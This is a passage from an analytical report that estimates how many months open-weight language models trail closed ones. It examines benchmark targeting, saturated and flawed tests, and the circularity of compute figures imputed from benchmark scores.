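DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The choice of tests can explain this six-month difference, but bad hosting can't. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and two of them had unpublished questions, ARC-AGI-2 and CAISI's own programming test, PortBench.

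| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (programming) | Private | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |

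At first sight, the two programming tests fit the targeting explanation. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 16 on PortBench, which is private. Points are harder to gain near the top of a scale, so odds give a fairer comparison, but the gap is still larger on PortBench. Opus 4.6's odds of success are 1.9 times V4 Pro's there, compared with 1.3 times on SWE-Bench Verified.

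GPT-5.4 mini complicates this because it is closed, yet scores within 3 points of V4 Pro on both tests. Either OpenAI targeted public programming tests with its small model as much as DeepSeek did, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones. Neither explanation implies that open developers are especially prone to targeting. However, V4 Pro beats GPT-5.4 mini by 3 to 7 points on all three of CAISI's public mathematics tests, which could be a sign of targeting or of DeepSeek's strength in mathematics.

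CAISI's weighting also affects the eight-month figure. CAISI gives five subjects equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test among the nine tests in its results table. V4 Pro's poor ARC-AGI-2 score therefore counts as much as its good scores on three mathematics tests combined.

The results for GLM-5.2 fit the targeting explanation even less well. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, a model six months older. That gap matches the lag Cloutier and colleagues measured between the same two models, so using CAISI's suite didn't lengthen the lag. This assessment did not include ARC-AGI-2.

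GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 42 percent on the private PortBench, compared with 87 and 61 percent for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's odds of solving a task are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so there is no sign that Z.ai targeted the public test more than Anthropic did. Relative to GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 does much worse on the private test than on the public one, but so does Opus 4.8, which beats GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and trails it by 17 points on PortBench. The gap between public and private test performance apparently varies about as much among closed developers as it does between open and closed ones.

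### Kimi K3 on Moonshot AI's tests and on other people's

Kimi K3 shows how a developer's choice of tests can affect the apparent lag. By scaling01's count of the results Moonshot AI published with the model in July 2026, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, released seven weeks earlier, on 30 of 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot AI concluded that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

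Twelve of the 30 wins over Opus 4.8 are on vision tests, and four of those tests repeat another test but give the model access to Python. Three of the 35 tests are Moonshot AI's own. scaling01 also noted that the list has no tests of cyber capabilities or long texts, and no serious mathematics benchmark.

The published scores look sound. On the programming test DeepSWE, K3 scored 67.5 when run with Moonshot AI's own software and 67.3 with the official leaderboard's software. On 17 July 2026, Artificial Analysis gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, comparable to Opus 4.8 and behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This ranking agrees with Moonshot AI's account.

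Agreement of this kind shows that a developer reported honest numbers. It can't rule out targeting, because a model that has memorised the answers to a public test will score just as well when someone else runs it. Tests that Moonshot AI left out, or whose questions it couldn't see, are more useful:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend (people's preferences) | 1,679 | Fable 5: 1,631; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,618 |
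| AA-Briefcase (private office tasks) | 1,547 | Fable 5: 1,583; Opus 4.8: 1,354 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (private) | about 39% | close to 90% for some |
| ExploitBench (public), tasks with full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average for the strongest |
| The Last Ones (simulated network attack) | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 on average for the strongest |

The mathematics and Code Arena figures come from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. The cyber results come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off.

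K3's results vary more with a test's subject than with whether the test is public. AA-Briefcase is private, and only Fable 5 beat K3 on it. ExploitBench is public, so Moonshot AI could have trained for it, but K3 did badly. The simplest explanation is that Moonshot AI worked hard on programming and office tasks, where K3 is very good even on unseen questions, and less on research mathematics and hacking. Moonshot AI's list of 35 tests made K3 look closer to the frontier by leaving out most of K3's weak subjects.

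The choice of tests changes the estimated lag by about as many months as the LessWrong study found between public and private tests. scaling01 put K3's lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, where agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the weight. On the ECI, which covers a wider range of subjects, scaling01 calculated an unofficial score of 155.5 and a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Some of the scores behind that estimate came from Moonshot AI.

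The lag may be even longer in everyday use. Moonshot AI admits to "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two leading closed models. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, puts K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and suspects that it does better on benchmarks than in practice. Benchmark targeting is only one possible reason for that difference. On AA-Briefcase, K3 took nearly an hour per task, about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis, and its score doesn't reflect that time.

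The LessWrong post suggests that the lag on real work is longer than even its private tests show, though it labels this as speculation. Its reasons are that large closed developers probably have more varied data, get more feedback from business customers, and depend less on benchmark scores for attention.

### How many months targeting could add

The middle of the private lag range is four months higher than the middle of the public one. If targeting accounts for that whole difference, adding it to Kimi K2.5's score lag of six months gives ten months, and scaling the score lag by the ratio of the private lag to the public one gives about 11. Both figures are probably too high, because the ECI already includes private tests such as WeirdML and ARC-AGI, and because hosting, sparse testing and subject matter also contribute to the gap between public and private lags.

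Even the full four months would be only a seventh of the 28-month gap between K2.5's score lag and its compute lag. Targeting could explain the whole gap only if K2.5 were no more capable than the original GPT-4 and 22 of its ECI points came from targeting. A private lag of 8 to 10 months rules that out.

The correction is larger when expressed in compute. Closed models improve by about 4.7 ECI points in four months, which corresponds to roughly a threefold difference in training compute. That is as large as the efficiency advantage over GPT-5 that K2.5 still had after the conversion.

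## Checking whether saturated tests hide the difference

Even if no developer trained for the tests, saturation could make the benchmark-based estimate of the lag too short, because the best closed models already score near the maximum and can't score much higher than open ones.

### How much a ceiling hides

As models improve, their scores on a test tend to follow an S-shaped logistic curve, the same one the ECI uses. The natural unit of distance on that curve is the logit. A score's logit is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. Going up one logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 anywhere on the curve, but the effect on the score depends on where the model starts. On a test with 198 questions, the number in GPQA Diamond, it looks like this:

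| | Weaker model | Model one logit better | Difference | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the scale | 50% | 73% | 46 questions | 4.9 |
| Near the top | 95% | 98% | 6 questions | 1.7 |

The standard error of one score is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n questions. The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared errors, which is 4.8 points for the pair in the middle of the scale and 1.8 points for the pair near the top. Analysts usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they call it real, so the second pair counts as a tie and the open model appears to have caught up. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, one logit is almost 5 ECI points, or about four months of progress by closed models.

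Repeating the test doesn't reduce the error much. Epoch AI ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond 16 times and still reported an error of 3 points, presumably because most of the error comes from the small number of questions. Comparing the two models question by question would help more, but Ho and colleagues found that many benchmarks have no question-level results.

GPQA Diamond is now saturated. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* ranks GPT-6 Astra first at 96.3 percent, two questions ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, at 95.3 percent. Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard because of saturation. That leaderboard ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February 2026, above the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and its top five models are within three questions of each other.

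It is useful to convert this noise into months:

noise in months = standard error of a score / monthly rise of the best closed score

The benchmark catalogue LabIndex lists Artificial Analysis's score for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as 94.1 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.2 points higher roughly half a year later, so the best score rose by about a third of a point a month. One standard error at this level is 1.5 points, which is more than four months of progress at that rate. A four-month lag on this test is therefore hard to distinguish from no lag.

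Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the gap between the top US and Chinese models has nearly closed. It also finds that AI progress is outpacing the evaluations. This is a reason for caution about the first finding, because scores converge as models approach a test's maximum, even if the models still differ in ability.

### Kimi K2.5 on an easy test

Take two imaginary 198-question tests with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21. The difficulty of the first equals Kimi K2.5's ECI, and the second is 14 points easier. The ECI values in Epoch AI's May 2026 table then imply these scores:

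| Model | Released | ECI | Matched test | Easy test | Correct answers on the easy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.3 | 45% | 94% | 186 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 50% | 95% | 188 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 59% | 97% | 191 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.5 | 75% | 98% | 195 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.2 | 78% | 99% | 195 |

On the matched test, GPT-5.2 Pro leads Kimi K2.5 by 28 points, or six standard errors. On the easy test, it leads by seven questions, or slightly less than two standard errors. An analyst who treated that lead as a tie would conclude that Kimi K2.5 had no lag behind the best closed model of its day.

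For an analyst who requires a higher score, the problem is instead that a few answers can change the lag. Four more correct answers would put Kimi K2.5 above GPT-5 and shorten the lag to 70 days, while three fewer would put it below o3 and lengthen the lag to nine months or more. An error in its ECI would move the lag between the same values. One standard error is three questions, so luck alone could produce either result.

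Saturation can also make the measured lag too long. For any open model that reaches 95.45 percent on Vals AI's version of GPQA Diamond, the lag is counted from February 2026, even if the model is as good as the newest closed model.

### Flawed questions lower the ceiling

A test can saturate well below 100 percent if some of its questions have wrong answers or unfair grading. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public repositories, and a model passes a task if its fix passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Often the hidden tests required a detail that the task description didn't mention, such as the name of a new function, or checked for features beyond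 those described.

That is 82 faulty tasks, or 16 percent of the set. If all the others are sound, a model that can't guess the missing details will score at most about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which is 97 percent of that ceiling. It had risen by only 6 points in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the models or the tasks explained the slow progress. Those 6 points amount to 1.2 logits when measured against a ceiling of 84 percent, but only 0.35 when measured against 100 percent.

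The lower ceiling also weakens one sign of benchmark targeting. In CAISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro was smaller on the public SWE-bench Verified (1.3 times the odds of success) than on the private PortBench (1.9 times). Measured against a ceiling of 84 percent, the SWE-bench Verified scores give a ratio of about 2.2, so V4 Pro's disadvantage is no smaller on the public test than on the private one. This result depends heavily on the error rate. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent, which would give a ratio of only 1.4 to 1.6.

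Some models score above the ceiling. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced that parameter. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent in CAISI's tests, above the 84 percent ceiling, so it probably passed some faulty tasks too. Points above the ceiling may measure memory more than programming ability. OpenAI found memorised solutions in closed models from three developers but did not probe any open models, so it isn't clear whether open or closed models gain more from memorisation.

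Epoch AI estimates that the first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43 percent in the three easier tiers and 40 percent in the hardest. An error rate of 43 percent limits the maximum score to 57 percent. Relative to that maximum, raw scores of 30 and 45 percent become 53 and 79 percent, and the gap between them grows from 0.65 to 1.2 logits. The ECI already includes this correction, and for models tested on both versions it uses only the repaired one.

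GPQA Diamond may have a similar problem. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI estimates that about 8 percent of the questions are invalid. If models could only guess among the four options on those questions, the highest expected score would be about 94 percent. The best models score higher, so either fewer questions are invalid or the models pick the expected answers for some other reason, such as having seen them before.

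### Floors on very hard tests

The curve is just as flat at the bottom, so a very hard test can also hide differences between models. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model on AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5, meets every requirement on 3 percent of the 91 tasks, or about three tasks. A model one logit worse would complete about one. Partial credit avoids this problem, and Artificial Analysis's rating on the same test still separates Fable 5 from Kimi K3, though not by much.

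The same test can include tasks that are too easy for the models and tasks that are too hard. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test in which nine closed models controlled a simulated robot. All nine got full marks for crossing a warehouse, and none put any laundry in the washing machine. Their averages over ten tasks still ranged from 29 to 71, but the warehouse task contributed nothing to that spread.

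Floor effects also distort estimates of past lags. yaroslavvb had to remove Solar Mini, an open model from early 2024, by hand because the current Artificial Analysis index ranks it above Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, which were stronger at the time. The index misranks them because all three models score close to the bottom on today's tests.

If only the open model gets the lowest possible score on a test, the test can't put an upper limit on its lag. For instance, Kimi K3's zero on ExploitBench doesn't show how many months it needs to reach the closed models' level.

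### What an index can fix

Saturated tests do limited damage to the ECI because a score on the flat part of a curve has little influence on the result. The steepness of a curve at score p is its slope × p × (1 − p). Ho and colleagues used a least-squares fit, in which a score's influence is proportional to the square of that steepness. A test on which a model scores 95 percent therefore has about 1/28 of the influence of an equally steep test on which it scores 50 percent. A higher slope also increases influence, so in the middle of the scale ARC-AGI has about seven times the influence of WeirdML. Kimi K2.5 should score fairly near the middle on both, so both are well suited to measuring it.

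This only works if open and closed models have results on enough of the same hard benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think the index overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models evaluated on them score near zero. The index then rates the first model to do well on such a benchmark too highly. If that model is closed, as is likely, the index overstates the gap until more results come in.

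Missing results can have the opposite effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 don't accept images, so they can't take VPCT, a visual physics test in the ECI. Epoch AI calculates each model's score from the tests that model took, so being unable to process images doesn't lower their scores.

Adding tests to the ECI also changes old scores, because Epoch AI fits all the data together. The index has grown from 41 benchmarks in June 2026 to 59. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over the open Qwen3-235B rose from 1.16 points in an earlier edition to 1.34 in May 2026. That 0.18-point change equals only about five days of progress at the closed frontier's usual pace. But GLM-5.1 was 0.06 points behind GPT-5. If its score had shifted by the same amount in its favour, its lag would have been measured from Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-5 and fallen from 243 days to 140.

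### The lag depends on the type of task

In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026), a co-founder of Doubleword, calculated the lag month by month on 18 metrics from Artificial Analysis. On the company's main Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't believe this. The average lag over all 18 metrics was flat at just under five months. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other metrics had grown moderately. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's count.

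An index weighted toward coding will therefore have a shorter and faster-falling lag than one that weights all subjects equally. Saturated coding tests could explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it, because Kimi K3 also beat Fable 5 in Code Arena, where people vote for the better of two results and there is no maximum score.

Epoch AI's furniture test is not yet saturated. Models get the official manual and a photo of a half-built piece of IKEA furniture, and must identify the faulty step, if any, and describe the mistake. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini* reports a score of 80 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, compared with 28 percent for the best model of November 2025. IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts Kimi K3 about 7 months behind on this test and about 4.4 months behind in general capability.

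The furniture test has only 60 photos from three builds, and its standard error is about 6 points, four times that of GPQA Diamond near the ceiling. But the best score on the furniture test rose by 5 points a month, so its error equals just over one month of progress, compared with more than four months on GPQA Diamond. Tom's Guide quotes Epoch AI's own doubts about whether the result applies to anything besides furniture.

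Even within one subject, the lag can depend on the length of the task. The UK's AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks.

| Type of task | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (Dborin) | Best at the time, mid-2026 | 1 to 2 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
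| General capability (IT之家) | Kimi K3 | 4.4 months |
| Long cyber attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 7 months |
| Furniture assembly (IT之家) | Kimi K3 | 7 months |

### How to check a published lag

An analyst with the individual scores can check for saturation in four steps:

1. Estimate each test's real ceiling from audits of its questions.
2. Drop every test on which the best closed model scores above a stated share of that ceiling, such as 90 percent, and every test on which most models are close to zero.
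3. Recalculate the lag from the remaining tests, then repeat with cut-offs of 80 and 95 percent.
4. Report the lowest and highest results, along with the number of tests left and their subjects.

The 90 percent cutoff is arbitrary. It would be better justified to drop tests on which one standard error corresponds to more than, say, two months, but that requires a longer record of closed-model scores.

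The August 2025 scores for EXAONE 4.0 32B give a lag of seven months with or without the saturated tests. A cut-off of 85 percent removes GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, because Grok 4 scored 87 percent on both, and leaves only the Artificial Analysis index.

The check is less reassuring for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of the five CAISI tests compared earlier, a 90 percent cut-off removes GPQA Diamond, the mathematics test and, given its 84 percent ceiling, SWE-bench Verified. That leaves PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, the two tests with unpublished questions. Opus 4.6's odds of success are about twice V4 Pro's on both. Part of the longer lag on private tests may therefore come from their difficulty, but these five tests can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of secrecy.

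Doing this properly for Kimi K2.5 would require its full set of scores. Kimi K3 can serve as a rough substitute. Its lag on the unsaturated furniture test is 2.6 months longer than its general lag, or 1.6 times as long. Applying that difference to Kimi K2.5's six-month lag gives a range of about 6 to 9.5 months. This correction shouldn't be added to the one for targeting, because largely the same tests are responsible for both. A ceiling on test scores also couldn't explain the remaining two years, because it hides differences only between models that are already close to it, and the original GPT-4 was 22 ECI points below Kimi K2.5.

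## Checking whether closed-model compute was inferred from scores

Benchmark targeting and saturation distort scores, which can affect the compute lag as well as the score lag. An analyst who doesn't know a closed model's size, training text or hardware may estimate its training compute from its scores. Compute estimated this way is imputed, while compute calculated from training details is counted. A compute lag based on imputed figures depends on the same scores as the score lag, including any errors in them, so neither lag can confirm the other.

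### How imputation works

In a mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act adds duties for developers, Epoch AI imputed the compute of language models whose developers had disclosed too little. The method has four steps:

1. Collect scores on several benchmarks, both for models with known compute and for the closed models.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of training compute, using only the models with known compute.
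3. Find the point on the curve with the closed model's score and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the answers from all the benchmarks.

Between its flat ends, such a curve is nearly a straight line. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute once a model is past 10²⁴ FLOP. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems of the MATH set, the rise is about 17 points, with much more scatter. Given a reference model with known compute, imputation comes down to one formula:

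imputed compute = reference compute × 10^(score difference / points per tenfold)

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 51 percent on GPQA Diamond when Epoch AI tested it. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56 percent. At 12 points per tenfold increase in training compute, that five-point lead implies 2.6 times as much compute, or about 10²⁶ FLOP. On MATH Level 5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led by one point, 46 to 45, which gives an estimate of 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's own estimate, the median over all the benchmarks it had, was 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

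### A few points can double the estimate

The score difference is in the exponent, so small errors grow quickly. The months in this table assume that closed developers' compute grows 5-fold a year:

| Error in the score | Error in compute, GPQA Diamond | Error in compute, MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.2-fold (1 month) | 1.1-fold (1 month) |
| 3 points | 1.8-fold (4 months) | 1.5-fold (3 months) |
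| 5 points | 2.6-fold (7 months) | 2.0-fold (5 months) |
| 10 points | 6.8-fold (14 months) | 3.9-fold (10 months) |

Errors of 3 points are ordinary. For example, Llama 3.1 405B's score on GPQA Diamond has a standard error of 3 points. Epoch AI has also found that evaluators get different scores for the same model, probably because they use different prompts and settings, which they often don't report.

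Differences in efficiency do more damage. Suppose an analyst keeps the slope of 12 points and draws the line through a different reference model each time:

| Reference model | Its training compute (FLOP) | Its GPQA Diamond score | Imputed compute of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 33% | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 51% | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
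| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 42% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |

The highest answer is more than 100 times the lowest. A line fitted to many models will fall between the two, at a point that depends on which other models are in the sample.

Developers can also raise a model's score without a new large training run. Between its February and September 2024 versions, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45 to 58 percent on GPQA Diamond and from 36 to 67 percent on MATH Level 5. Inferring compute from these scores would give the later version 12 times as much compute as the earlier one based on GPQA Diamond, and 67 times as much based on MATH Level 5. Google kept the model's name, so most of the gain probably came from later stages of training, which used a small share of total training compute at the time.

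Epoch AI took precautions against this. It fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, because the closed models in question were probably more efficient than that family. It didn't impute compute for reasoning models such as o1, which use extra compute to answer. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro because that model came out later than the others, and better methods would have made its imputed compute too high.

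It then tested the method by removing a model with known compute, refitting the curves and imputing the missing figure as if the model were closed. On average the result was off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. If compute grows 5-fold a year, a factor of 2.2 is six months of growth, as long as Kimi K2.5's entire score lag. The largest error in the published results was for DeepSeek-V2, whose imputed compute was 4.6 times the true figure.

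### When both sides are imputed

Suppose an analyst estimates the compute of an open model and every closed model from their benchmark scores, using a single curve on which compute always rises with score. Estimated compute then ranks the models in the same order as their scores, so the first closed model to match the open model's compute is also the first to match its score. The compute-based and benchmark-based lags therefore run between the same two release dates and are equal, even if the curve's shape and slope are wrong.

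When compute is inferred from scores, a plausible lag is not evidence that the FLOP figures behind it are right, as Kimi K2.5 shows. Compute can be inferred from a line that passes through GPT-4 (ECI score 126.0, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and rises 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, the slope derived from Ho and colleagues. On that line, Kimi K2.5's score of 148.2 corresponds to 6.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a thousand times what Moonshot AI used, and GPT-5's score of 150.0 corresponds to 9.7 × 10²⁷. GPT-5 is still the first closed model above Kimi K2.5, so the "compute lag" is 173 days, the same as the score lag.

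Analysts can usually calculate an open model's training compute from the parameter and token counts its developer discloses. Kimi K3 is an exception because Moonshot AI hasn't published its token count. If analysts infer compute from benchmark scores for both K3 and closed models, their compute-based estimate of K3's lag will reproduce its benchmark lag.

### When only the closed side is imputed

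More often the analyst counts the open model's compute and imputes the closed models'. Let C be the open model's counted compute and P the compute that the curve predicts from its score. Closed models reached the open model's score one score lag ago, and at that moment their imputed compute was P, because the analyst read it off the same curve. To find when it was C, the analyst has to go back further, by the time it took to grow from C to P:

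compute lag = score lag + 12 × log₁₀(P / C) / r

Here r is the yearly growth of imputed closed compute in powers of ten, and both lags are in months. If the open model is less efficient than the curve, P is smaller than C, and the compute lag is shorter than the score lag.

Closed models gain 14 ECI points a year and 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, so r is about 1.6. If the curve predicts Kimi K2.5's counted compute exactly, the compute lag is just under six months. The lag is about nine months if the curve predicts three times the counted figure, and about 13 months if it predicts ten times.

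The counted figure for the open model shows only how efficient that model is compared with the models used to fit the curve, not how many chips closed developers used. When the two lags agree, the analyst learns only that the open model lies on the curve, and a model that helped to fit the curve is likely to lie near it anyway.

Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o come close to a real example. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to impute 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o, the same as its counted figure for Llama, one of the models used to test the method. GPT-4o came out ten weeks earlier, so an analyst could report a compute lag of about two months. But the compute figures match because the two models have similar scores. GPT-4o scored 49 percent on GPQA Diamond and 48 percent on MATH Level 5, while Llama scored 51 and 45 percent.

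### When an imputed gap is divided by a growth rate

An analyst may also start from the compute gap at one date. The analyst imputes the compute of the best open and best closed models, takes the ratio, and calculates how long closed developers' training compute takes to grow by that factor. The growth rate comes from counted figures, so the result looks like independent evidence.

Let g and h again be the yearly growth of closed compute and of efficiency, in powers of ten. If open models are L months behind in scores, the best closed models have gained (g + h) × L / 12 powers of ten of effective compute since they were at the open models' level. A curve that holds efficiency fixed turns all of that gain into FLOP. Dividing by g gives

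compute lag = score lag × (g + h) / g

Epoch AI puts the average score lag since January 2026 at four months. If compute grows 5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for the largest runs, and efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and 2.5-fold in four months. Compute alone takes 6.7 months to grow 2.5-fold, so the analyst reports a compute lag of about seven months.

That result is only the score lag rescaled. It can be mistaken for a finding because it is longer than the score lag, as a compute lag should be when methods improve, and because the usual conversion, multiplying by g / (g + h), gives exactly four months again. The figures match because the analyst has multiplied by a fraction and then by its inverse. If efficiency grew 6-fold a year, the same scores would give a compute lag of 8.5 months, and the conversion would still return four.

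The choice of curve matters just as much. At 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points implies a 7- to 8-fold difference in compute. That is about 15 months of growth at 5-fold a year. Neither calculation uses a count of any closed developer's chips.

### How score errors reach the compute figures

Targeting by open developers can make the compute imputed to closed models too low, because the curve is fitted to models with known compute, which tend to be open. The models Epoch AI names in its accuracy test all come from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. If their developers gained 2 points on GPQA Diamond through targeting and closed developers gained nothing, the curve would be 2 points too high and every closed model's imputed compute would be about a third too low. Targeting by a closed developer would make the imputed compute of its own models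 too high.

Saturation makes the estimate unstable, because where the curve is flat, a small difference in score implies a large difference in compute. On a curve that rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute at its midpoint, one extra point raises the imputed compute of a model scoring 50 percent by about a fifth and triples that of a model scoring 95 percent.

If a closed model's compute is estimated from its benchmark scores using a curve fitted to older models, gains from better methods will look like extra compute. Denain found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older ones trained with the same compute. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a closed model released two years after the models on the curve will appear to have used about nine times as much compute as it did.

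The slope also overstates the effect of compute, because larger models tend to be newer and so benefit from better methods. If compute and efficiency had always grown in step, at 5-fold and 3-fold a year, compute would account for only about 7 of the 12 points gained on GPQA Diamond for each tenfold increase in compute. Two models released on the same day with scores 12 points apart would then differ almost 50-fold in compute, but the line would imply a tenfold difference. Real samples also include small new models, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

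### What individual estimates rest on

These errors matter only for closed-model compute figures that were inferred from scores, so this section checks which ones were. Most of the figures in this table come from Epoch AI's 2025 list, but those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from its May 2026 table.

| Closed model | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Depends on scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Reports of hardware and training time | No |
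| Mistral Large | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Reported cost | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Developer's remarks on cost | No |
| Inflection-2.5 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | Developer's comparison with GPT-4, raised because of its scores | Partly |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Hardware details and scores | Partly |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Scores | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Scores | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Scores, with a remark on cost as support | Yes |
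| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Scaled up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Indirectly |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | Probably not directly |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | xAI's statements about its hardware | No |

Kimi K2.5's compute lag passes this check. The model's own compute is counted, and the estimate for GPT-4, the closed model used for comparison, comes from secondhand reports about hardware and training time, not benchmark scores. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for GPT-4, 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is entirely above Kimi K2.5's compute.

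Compute figures that look like direct counts can still depend on benchmark scores. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 used 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI recorded 10²⁵ FLOP because the model outperformed Inflection-2, for which Inflection AI had reported that amount. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 depends on scores indirectly, since it starts from a range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose own figure is imputed from scores.

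Epoch AI based its compute estimate for Z.ai's GLM-4 on a guessed parameter count and used scores as supporting evidence. It wrote in its notes that GLM-4 "gets close to" GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. The notes had no compute estimate for any of those three models, so the comparison couldn't have tested the guess. GLM-4 also wasn't especially close to them in Epoch AI's own tests. It scored 36 percent on GPQA Diamond, while the other three scored between 43 and 48 percent. Epoch AI later listed the GLM-4 compute figure as "high-precision", although its notes had allowed for a tenfold error in either direction.

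Other researchers also reuse partly imputed figures. Kumar and Manning (2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*) used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the size of the largest training run of 2023, and sorted that year's models into tenfold bands below it. They forecast 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. They don't compare compute with benchmark scores, so an error in the Gemini figure could shift their bands but wouldn't make the forecast circular.

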